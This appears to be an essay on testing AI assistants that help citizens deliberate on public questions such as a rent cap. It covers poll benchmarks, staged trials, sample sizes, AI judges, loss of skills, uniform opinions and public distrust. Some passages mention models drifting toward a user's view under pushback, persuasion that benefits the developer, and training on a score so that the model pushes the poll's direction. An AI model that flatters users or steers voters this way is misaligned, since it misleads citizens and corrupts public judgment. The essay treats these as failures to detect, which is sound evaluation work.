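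The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. The 36 proposals about chatbots may have aged even faster, since the people who discussed them in 2023 had much weaker systems in mind than today's. Both the polls and the experiment involved only Americans, so a match is weak evidence of how the same models would affect voters in Finland or South Korea.

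The hardest case for the benchmark is a model that informs people better than the poll did. If good new research on rent caps appears after a poll, an assistant that explains it accurately may move people the opposite way from the poll, which would lower its score. Hewitt and colleagues think it would be wrong to penalise this, and recommend investigating each large divergence. They would worry most about divergences that benefit the model's developer, such as a model making people more willing to let chatbots use their online activity.

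A negative correlation would be a good reason to investigate a model, but a positive one is only weak evidence that the model's influence is legitimate, because many bad ways of persuading people could also produce it.

### Why the score should not become a training target

Hewitt and colleagues say developers should not train models to score well on the benchmark. They don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal, partly because people in another random sample of the public might have changed their minds differently.

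Training on the score would also reward a model for replacing voters' judgment with that of a poll's participants, because the easiest way to reproduce the poll's shifts is to learn the direction of each one and argue for it. A voter who asked such an assistant about taxes would get arguments for whatever 523 people came to think in Dallas in 2019, without knowing that the assistant had been trained to make them.

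Other measures of deliberation have the same weakness. A developer could raise scores on the Discourse Quality Index by teaching people to begin every message with "I see your point", or on the Deliberative Reason Index by persuading everyone of a single account of the housing market. Enríquez and colleagues sensibly want researchers to evaluate AI on deliberative quality instead of engagement or satisfaction, but their proposed measures include consensus formation. An assistant trained for consensus would score poorly if it helped a tenant and a landlord discover that they disagree more than they thought, even though that might be the most useful thing either of them learned.

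Developers can reduce this risk by testing on polls that took place after they trained the model. Kroner Dale and colleagues say the benchmark needs a steady supply of new polls and should be used alongside tests of whether a model increases belief in true information and represents different viewpoints fairly. Because experiments with people are slow, the researchers also plan to simulate users for each new model and run a human experiment only if the simulation gives unusual results. That would save money, but the simulated Americans in Wali and Tayyab's study became less hostile to the other party after reading about pasta and chess. With a simulation that unreliable, developers could fail to notice that a model misleads real voters, so they should run some human experiments whatever the simulation shows.

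### Four tests, from cheapest to slowest

An organiser could use a sequence of tests to catch different failures, because no single score can show whether an assistant supports public judgment. They would run the cheap tests first and continue only if the assistant passed. The table applies the sequence to an assistant for the rent-control vote.

| Test | Main outcome | Comparison | What counts as failure |
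|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of transcripts | Accuracy, and coverage of each side's main arguments | The vetted briefing, and matched conversations with users on the other side | Landlords get clearly more errors or weaker arguments than tenants, or the reverse |
| Randomised trial with individuals | Whether people can state the case against their own view well enough for its supporters to accept it | Reading the briefing, talking to a trained person, or an unrelated chat | People do no better than those who read the briefing, or many who change their minds can give only false reasons |
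| Randomised trial with groups that talk afterwards | Quality of the discussion, as scored by people, and change in the Deliberative Reason Index | Groups whose members prepared in each of the other three ways | Neither outcome is better than in the briefing groups |
| Field study lasting a year | Whether people can explain their votes unaided, and how often they discuss politics with people who disagree | Residents who get the briefing by post, or nothing | People explain their votes less well than residents who got nothing, or talk to opponents less often |

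An audit should cover whole conversations, because a model may answer the first question neutrally and then shift toward the user's view as the user keeps arguing. Auditors could have matched users, such as a tenant and a landlord, each push back five times. They could also read real conversations from people who agree to share them. Reviewers from both campaigns would then check the transcripts, much as an advisory committee checks a briefing. But an audit can't show what people take away from a conversation, since a reader may skip the second half of a balanced answer.

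In the trial with individuals, everyone would spend the same time on the issue, since an assistant that holds people's attention for 20 minutes will probably teach them more than a booklet they read for five. The human partner would follow the same instructions as the assistant and also communicate by text. Comparing the assistant with the human partner would show whether any benefit comes from AI or from having somebody ask questions.

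An assistant that does worse in a test than a human partner has not necessarily failed, because few cities can afford a human partner for every voter. It should count as a failure if the assistant does worse than a briefing booklet, since a booklet is cheaper and a committee can approve every word of it. An assistant that only matched the booklet would need some other advantage, such as reaching people who would never open one.

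The trial should measure several outcomes, because an assistant may improve one without another. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a model asked people to set out arguments for their views but gave them no information. Participants became less extreme, cooperated more across party lines and got better at seeing other perspectives, but their arguments did not improve. Measuring only the quality of their arguments would have missed the other changes.

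In the group trial, members would prepare separately, discuss the cap together, and give their final opinions in private. In some groups, only one member should have used the assistant. Li and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same preparation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a real assembly, one well-prepared member might improve the discussion for everybody or dominate it.

If opinions in the assistant groups moved further towards one side than in any of the other groups, the researchers should find out why before the city uses the assistant. The assistant would fail the test if the transcripts showed that it had caused the movement by misstating or omitting arguments. The movement alone wouldn't be a failure, because the assistant might have explained something that the briefing left out.

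Field studies take longest, but only they show what happens when people can ignore the assistant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's eight-week experiment shows that researchers can randomly assign people a chatbot for everyday use. A year-long study would be better for testing public judgment, because the opinions that changed in Dallas had mostly changed back after ten months. Researchers should also report how many people dropped out of each group, since those who find an assistant useless are likely to leave first.

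### How many groups a trial needs

Members of a group influence each other, so a trial that assigns whole groups to different kinds of preparation has to use the group as the unit of analysis. Three people who heard the same persuasive landlord in their group don't provide three independent pieces of evidence about the assistant.

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of *d* = 0.3, or three-tenths of a standard deviation in the groups' scores. This is about the gain that Li and colleagues found from talking to their assistant instead of watching a video. The researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of groups needed in each arm, meaning each condition of the trial, is roughly:

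*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / 0.09 ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of *d*, halving the difference quadruples the number of groups needed.

| Difference to detect (*d*) | Groups per arm | People per arm, in groups of 3 | People per arm, in groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 | 630 |
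| 0.3 | 175 | 525 | 1,750 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,179 | 3,930 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,710 | 15,700 |

Researchers who mistakenly treated the 525 people in groups of three as independent would think they could detect a difference of 0.17.

Li and colleagues had between 128 and 132 groups per arm and report more than 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.3. By the formula above, 130 groups per arm give only about 68%. Both figures can be right if the analysis adjusted for factors that predict a group's score, such as its topic and its members' initial opinions. If these factors explain a share *R*² of the variation between groups, the number of groups needed falls to *n* × (1 − *R*²). To reach 80% power with 130 groups per arm, they would have to explain about a quarter of the variation. That's plausible, but researchers planning a new trial shouldn't count on it.

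Researchers need to do the same calculation for subgroups. Only 88 of Li and colleagues' groups, about 29 per arm, had no opposing views. With so few groups, the experiment had 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.73 or larger, and its estimate for like-minded groups was very imprecise.

The full trial would have four arms: the assistant, the briefing, the human partner and the unrelated chat. With 175 groups of three in each arm, it would need 700 groups, or 2,100 people. About a fifth of the people Li and colleagues recruited never ended up in a completed group, so the organisers would have to recruit about 2,600. Li and colleagues paid participants $10 for a half-hour session. At that rate, paying the 2,100 who finish would cost about $21,000, plus the cost of the human partners. A large developer can easily afford this.

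Planning for a difference of 0.3 may be too optimistic, though, because that figure comes from a comparison with an irrelevant video, and the advantage over a good briefing is likely to be smaller. A tie with the human partner also wouldn't prove that the assistant is as good. With 175 groups per arm, the margin of error is about 0.21 either way, so a tie could hide a difference two-thirds as large as the one the trial was designed to detect.

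Field studies need far more people because most of those offered the assistant won't use it for the vote. If a city offers it to residents and 10% of them ask about the rent cap, a benefit of 0.3 among those users becomes an average of 0.03 across everyone offered it. Detecting that would take about 17,400 people per arm. Researchers could recruit far fewer people by choosing those who already plan to ask AI about the vote, but the result would then apply only to that kind of voter.

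### Can AI judge the discussions?

The 391 groups in Li and colleagues' experiment sent 10,486 messages. At that rate, 700 groups would send about 19,000, and if three people scored each one, they would have to give more than 56,000 ratings. Researchers therefore want language models to do the scoring.

These AI judges may reward polish over reasoning. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. People rarely use headings in a group chat, so this bias may do little harm there. The greater risk is that people in the chat pick up an assistant's phrasing and the judge rewards it.

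Discussion can also score highly while reasoning improves little, as in Flechtner's simulated assemblies, where gains on the Deliberative Reason Index were small and depended on the topic.

Human raters also like polish. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine AI configurations. Members of the public who compared excerpts ranked all nine AI configurations above every student. Under a formal system that tracked claims, reasons and concessions, the AI ranked much lower and the students were competitive with it. However, that system relied on language models to label the debaters' moves. It also counted conceding the main claim as a loss, so the AI may have lost some debates because its developers had trained it to be agreeable rather than because it reasoned badly.

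### Judges that agree with each other

Researchers often check AI judges by comparing several of them, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), which automates the writing of codebooks for scoring discourse, treats high agreement between different models as a sign that a scheme is clear and objective.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), AI judges scored analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges agreed with each other about how comprehensive the analyses were far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's scores correlated with the human average at only 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations are low partly because the human scores are noisy. When three annotators agree that little, even a perfect judge would correlate with their average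 at only about 0.5. But the result does show that agreement among models is no substitute for checking them against people.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among AI judges improved accuracy less than expected, because the judges tended to be wrong on the same items. Stronger models were less biased, but one of the best still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Soumik reports almost no position bias, but measures it as a net preference for the first answer, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

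AI judges matched people better in one study than in another, probably because the tasks differed in how much people agree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on a general set of answers and found that 27 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators agreed at 0.80, which suggests that the answers were fairly clear-cut. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models and people rated summaries of public opinion, and the correlations between their ratings never exceeded 0.4. Whether a summary represents someone's opinion is partly a personal judgment, and so is whether a message shows respect for landlords.

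Training a judge model on human ratings helps somewhat. The scores of a small model trained on 3,600 ratings of summaries had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same comparison. But a judge trained this way can also learn people's preference for polished writing.

### Checking the judge

The most important check is whether a judge makes the same errors in every arm of the trial. The comparison between arms is still fair if the judge scores every message one point too high, but if it overrates only messages from people who talked to the assistant, the assistant will look more helpful than it is.

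A small scoring bias would be enough to produce the whole gain from the assistant in Li and colleagues' experiment, which was 0.23 points on the total score. Gemma, the model that did the scoring, came within one point of the human raters on only 48% of the messages that both considered relevant. Random errors would mostly average out over thousands of messages, but a slight bias toward the assistant's phrasing would not. The human raters scored only 36 messages from each arm, too few to detect a bias of 0.23. If the gaps between human and AI scores have a standard deviation of two points, detecting it would take roughly 1,200 messages per arm. In a trial with four arms, people would score about a quarter of the messages, without knowing which arm each came from.

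Human coders make mistakes too. Liu (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five AI systems label 2,560 messages from educators. The AI labels overlapped much less with the human labels than the human labels did with each other. Yet an expert who didn't know which coding was which preferred the human coding 51.5% of the time and the AI coding 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. On several labels, the human coders shared a bias that the expert rejected. When human and AI scores differ, a trial should send some of the disputed messages to an expert who doesn't know the source of each score, rather than assume that the people are right.

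Several easier measures also help. The judge should come from a different company than the assistant, and the researchers should remove formatting from the answers before it scores them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models that reasoned before giving a verdict were less affected by the length and order of answers. Soumik had models reason step by step against a list of criteria, then repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, but only to 69.5%.

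Researchers can also test a judge by planting made-up messages among the real ones. One might read, "I deeply value everyone's perspective, and I believe a balanced framework can honour both security and growth." Another might read, "dont cap new flats, my brothers firm already dropped two sites over it, cap the old ones." Only the second contains a reason, a piece of evidence and a compromise. If the judge scores the first higher, the researchers shouldn't use its scores to decide whether the assistant improved the discussion.

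## Could reliance on assistants weaken citizens' skills or democratic legitimacy?

An assistant could pass every test in a trial and still cause harm that builds up too slowly for the trial to detect, or that affects people who took no part in it. Citizens who rely on the assistant for years may get worse at arguing without it. If millions of them consult the same few models, their arguments may become alike. Some people may refuse to join a deliberation that uses AI, and the companies that own the models may gain influence over public decisions without anyone having authorized it.

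### Losing practice

*How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026) compares deliberative skills to muscles, which weaken without exercise. The paper is by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. It lists seven skills and describes uses of AI that would give people practice and uses that would do the work for them.

| Skill | AI does the work | AI gives people practice |
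|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Infers a member's opinion from their age and other data | Asks which values lie behind the opinion |
| Reasoning | Weighs the experts' competing claims | Turns a long information pack into a podcast |
| Dialogue | Writes a member's contribution | Translates what other members say |
| Vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict) | Softens an angry remark before anyone hears it | Points out an objection the group has passed over |
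| Collaboration | Sorts the group's ideas into themes | Offers a first summary for members to revise |
| Imagination | Describes the city's possible futures | Finds out what other cities have tried |
| Facilitation | Runs the discussion | Prompts a member who is learning to run it |

DemocracyNext tells the two kinds of use apart with a test borrowed from the scientist David Krakauer, which is whether the ability remains once the tool is taken away. People who trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. By this test, software that transcribes a meeting doesn't weaken members' deliberative skills, since typing up notes was never part of deliberating. Sorting their own ideas into themes is part of it. One facilitator called this work the heart of the process, and others noticed the energy in the room drop when AI did it.

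Few researchers have tested whether relying on assistants weakens people's skill at deliberation, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks. DemocracyNext cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension lowered people's performance once the help stopped. The experiment measured actual performance rather than people's own assessment of it, but it covered a very short period and neither task was political.

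A second set of experiments is closer to deliberation because it measured people's willingness to suspend judgment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered questions and could say that they didn't know. Giving them the option of consulting an AI nearly eliminated that response. In one study of 310 people, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three wrong AI answers to the question, chosen at random. People still almost stopped saying "I don't know", so they were not simply responding to good information.

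This matters in an assembly because useful questions often come from members who don't know something. A member who doesn't know whether a rent cap leads to fewer repairs may ask the economist, and then everyone hears the answer. If the member has already got an answer from a phone, there is less reason to ask.

In Li and colleagues' experiment on guided reflection, by contrast, people argued somewhat better afterwards in discussions where the assistant could not help them. This is close to Krakauer's test, and the assistant passed it, though the discussions took place only a few minutes later. The most likely reason for the difference is that the reflection assistant asked questions, whereas people in the other experiments could get answers. Nobody has compared the two kinds of assistant over months, and losing a skill would probably take that long.

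The evidence that assemblies build skills is also weaker than the comparison with muscles suggests. DemocracyNext cites findings that participants become more tolerant of others' political views, trust fellow citizens more and feel more able to influence politics. These are self-reported attitudes from surveys, and people can feel more capable of arguing about an issue such as rents without having become better at it.

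Assemblies are also too rare to teach most citizens deliberative skills. The paper counts over 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide. At 100 people each, that is about 100,000 participants, roughly a tenth of the population of one large city. If AI does weaken citizens' skills, it will be mostly through everyday use, such as asking an assistant what to think about a ballot measure instead of arguing about it with a neighbour.

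### Sameness

Suppose 101 residents vote on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a rent cap will reduce the number of rental flats within five years. Each has a 55% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, because many of the mistakes cancel out. This illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them.

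Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* what would happen to the theorem if AI agents voted in place of citizens. The same question arises if citizens cast their own votes but copy the same assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 70% of the time, much more often than any resident.

| Residents who copy the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
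| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 70% |
| All 101 | 70% |

When 20 people copy the assistant, each of them becomes more accurate, but the group becomes less accurate. Their identical votes are usually enough to decide a close result, so when the assistant is wrong, the majority usually is too. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would make the group more accurate instead, and that level of accuracy may be realistic on some factual questions. But Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't apply to questions with no right answer, such as how much a pensioner's secure tenancy should count. On those questions, an assembly in which everyone has prepared with the same model may miss some arguments, because it hears the usual five from 20 people each and never hears a sixth.

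Some evidence suggests that models favour what is common. Lazar and Manuali cite research on "generative monoculture", which suggests that models summarise frequent points well but often miss rare and important ones. *Habermolt* measures this effect most directly for political opinions. It found that the opinions agents wrote from notes resembled each other more than those they wrote after interviewing their users. Because a model did the writing in both cases, neither finding shows that people who consult a model start to sound or think alike.

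The best evidence so far on political opinions themselves is mildly reassuring. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the spread of opinion did not shrink after people discussed policies with chatbots. But those conversations were short, and people can keep different opinions while borrowing the same arguments to support them.

People have always borrowed arguments from newspapers, parties and each other, but organisers can make this less likely by having members work out their own views before they see anyone else's. At assemblies in Japan, members have used an app called Cartographer to do this. After an expert speaks, each member answers the app's questions about what they think and don't yet understand, and the table then looks at everyone's results on a shared screen. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries still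 shape what people think. DemocracyNext reports that Aoyama calls this danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that software phrases people's views for them so smoothly that they take the words for their own.

### The AI penalty

Everything so far assumes that people take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether mentioning AI makes them less willing to do so. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people chosen to resemble the German adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, and otherwise kept the descriptions nearly the same. After each description, people rated their interest in taking part and the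 quality of discussion they expected.

| Outcome | Human does the job | AI does the job | Difference on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% | −0.30 |
| Expects good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% | −0.29 |

The first row means that AI deterred about one in six of the people who would otherwise have been interested. Among those who at least once had no interest in an AI version, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. People disliked AI most in the jobs that experts consider most promising, such as summarising content and aggregating opinions. This is a problem for governments, which most often use AI for summarising. People rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less suited to it.

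The penalty was much larger among people who were already more worried about AI's risks. The study's estimates were about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

This is good evidence about first reactions, but nobody in the study interacted with an AI or received a real invitation. Everyone also rated both human and AI versions, which may have sharpened the contrast. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reasonably reply that people decide whether to accept an invitation before they experience the event, so first reactions are what count. The Finns who used the Stanford platform were mostly satisfied, but they had already agreed to take part.

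A smaller turnout could still fill an assembly's 100 seats, but it could leave some views underrepresented. Attitudes to AI cut across education and class, so an assembly could match the city on age, income and schooling and still have too few members who distrust AI. This might hardly matter for an assembly on rent control, but it would be serious for one on data centres or facial recognition. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI on the form people return after the initial lottery and use the answers to balance the final draw, though this only works if enough sceptics return the form.

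*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication, though it covers a different subject. In this later experiment, 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain imagined that a political campaign they disagreed with had contacted them through either a person or a chatbot. They found the chatbot less acceptable by more than half a point on a 7-point scale, and thought worse of the organisation behind it by about as much. But they were about as willing to take part in either case, with differences of 0.02 and −0.03 points.

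Both studies found that people judge AI-run politics more harshly, but their results differ on whether it discourages people from taking part. The setting may explain the difference, since arguing with a hostile campaign is not much like sitting in an assembly. If the later result also held for assemblies, a city that used AI could fill its assembly easily and still lose the trust of residents who only read about it.

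### Who controls the system

Some political theorists object to using AI in public deliberation as "technosolutionism", the habit of treating political problems as technical ones. Organisers say AI can make assemblies bigger, faster and cheaper, but the critics reply that the main problems are opposing interests and unequal power. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord, for example, can do more about these in a tenants' union than as one of 10,000 people typing opinions into a platform. In the critics' view, the platform depoliticises the dispute by turning a conflict between organised groups into a set of individual preferences to be processed. It also gives technology companies, which have their own interests, a role in public decisions.

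Much of this also applies to assemblies without AI. A civic lottery picks individuals and bypasses unions and parties whether or not software summarises what participants say, and a city can still include the tenants' union by asking it to testify and to vet the briefing. The objection about ownership is more specific to AI and harder to answer. Weinberg, who favours using AI in deliberation, says that public bodies often lack the staff to evaluate what they buy and routinely waive their right to audit it. Electoral technology has international monitoring norms, but deliberative AI has no established certification. DemocracyNext adds that a supplier could raise its prices or a political dispute could cut off access to a model. It suggests publicly developed models such as Spain's ALIA, and recommends keeping enough skilled people to run an assembly without software.

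Lazar and Manuali would instead keep language models well away from formal decisions, whoever owns them, but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. Their argument starts from six things democracy is good for: it treats citizens as equals, authorises those who govern, lets people take part in public life (which is worthwhile in itself), reconciles opponents, gives people the chance to change each other's minds, and pools what they know.

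The most important consideration is reconciliation, which means getting the losing side to accept the result. Suppose the assembly recommends a cap by 55 votes to 45. The landlords can accept this, even if they hate it, because they saw the votes and can count them. If a language model instead combines everyone's opinions into a recommendation, the landlords can't inspect how it did so, and a second run might come out differently. They also can't rule out that somebody manipulated it, so nobody can show them that they lost fairly. Lazar and Manuali think the lack of participation is a further drawback, because people don't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an agent.

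They are less strict about summaries, which could help democracy if accurate, but they would hold software to a higher standard than human staff. An official who misreads comments can be held accountable, and different officials' biases tend to cancel out, while one model may repeat the same bias in every consultation that uses it. Some of their evidence that models handle long documents badly comes from 2023 and 2024 systems, so that part of the case is probably weaker now. The point about losers' reasons to accept a result doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

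The argument is strong against letting a model aggregate opinions into a decision. It is weaker against letting a model draft a recommendation that members then amend and vote on, because the landlords can still count the votes.

Keeping AI out of formal deliberation also shifts its use to the informal sphere, where there is the least oversight, because a voter alone with a chatbot has no facilitator or opponent to object to what it produces. Lazar and Manuali are probably right that the informal sphere can tolerate more error, since no single answer there binds anyone. But a slant in a popular assistant could affect more votes than a bad summary in a formal deliberation would.

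### The case for scale and access

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, the best-known defender of using AI to bring deliberation to many more people, argues that software could ease the trade-off between deliberation and mass participation by translating, facilitating, checking facts and grouping similar views. She concedes that millions of people can't all join one conversation and would have to settle for an approximation, such as many small discussions that AI connects. She has also said that AI companies' incentives conflict with the common good, so one can support the technology without trusting its owners.

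An assembly of 100 in a city of a million gives each resident a one in 10,000 chance of a seat. With 10,000 participants the chance rises to one in 100, but 99% of residents would still be left out, and whether the extra participants deliberate or merely submit comments depends on the design. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the city used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg says that a municipal government could not previously have handled so many. This helps people whose responses would otherwise have gone unread, but the residents were writing to the city and not to each other.

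The people who run these events want much the same things. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports on five workshops with 35 people from advocacy and civic groups. Participants struggled to include people whom such events usually miss, build a shared understanding, explain how they reached a result, and work at larger scale and in more languages. The European Union has 24 official languages, and so 552 possible directions of translation. The EU's own citizens' panels have relied on simultaneous interpretation, but interpreters are expensive, and an organiser with less money may have to choose between AI translation and asking some members to manage in a language they speak poorly. If it is accurate, translation also leaves participants to weigh the arguments themselves. But machine translation is worst in languages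 with little written text to learn from, whose speakers may already be at a disadvantage.

Access also means helping people with little time or confidence. Someone who cares for a parent can't give up a weekend, but could answer questions on a phone at night. In the outreach experiment, British participants who were more inclined to avoid political conversations responded more favourably to the idea of talking to a chatbot instead of a campaigner. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The British result hints that an assistant might reach people who would never speak up in a room of strangers. But if they only talked to the assistant, they would still not meet anyone who disagrees with them.

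### Real assemblies and their oversight

Assemblies have so far used AI mostly for limited jobs, with people checking or finishing the work.

| Event | What AI did | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 members | Summarised each day in members' own languages, seven in all | Facilitators reviewed the summaries |
| A mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany | Answered members' questions about what experts had told them | The database held only the experts' information, and researchers observed throughout |
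| Citizens' Assembly on Energy Consumption, Finland, 2025 | Helped members write their joint statement | Researchers observed, and surveyed members and facilitators |

The German chatbot described in *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) is the closest real example of attaching an assistant to a vetted text. Members could consult it whenever they liked. Blank's observations, interviews and three rounds of surveys can show how members used the chatbot and what they thought of it, but not whether it improved their reasoning, because the study covered only one assembly.

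The Finnish pilot brought AI further into the assembly's own work. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes possible uses, including formulating questions for experts and summarising, prioritising and editing the arguments in the statement. Prioritising arguments is close to weighing them, so it needs more supervision than translation does.

The same team then designed a randomised experiment with about 400 Finnish students, held in spring 2026. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, separates two uses of AI, helping people learn and combining their viewpoints. Some students get both, some get one and some get neither. This is the right comparison because AI that helps students learn can leave them to weigh the viewpoints themselves, while AI that combines their viewpoints may do the weighing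 for them. Each comparison has about 200 students per group, so the smallest difference the experiment could detect is roughly 0.28 standard deviations. That minimum rises once the analysis allows for students influencing each other.

Oversight gets harder as more people take part, which is a problem for Landemore's case. Facilitators can read 40 summaries in an evening. Checking how software had classified 4,000 comments, at two minutes each, would take one person about 133 hours, and 100,000 comments would take more than 3,300. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software categorised their own comments and letting them report mistakes, which spreads the work because each person checks only their own. But few *Habermolt* users revised what their agents had written, so a city would also need to pay people to check a random sample, and to publish how many errors they found.
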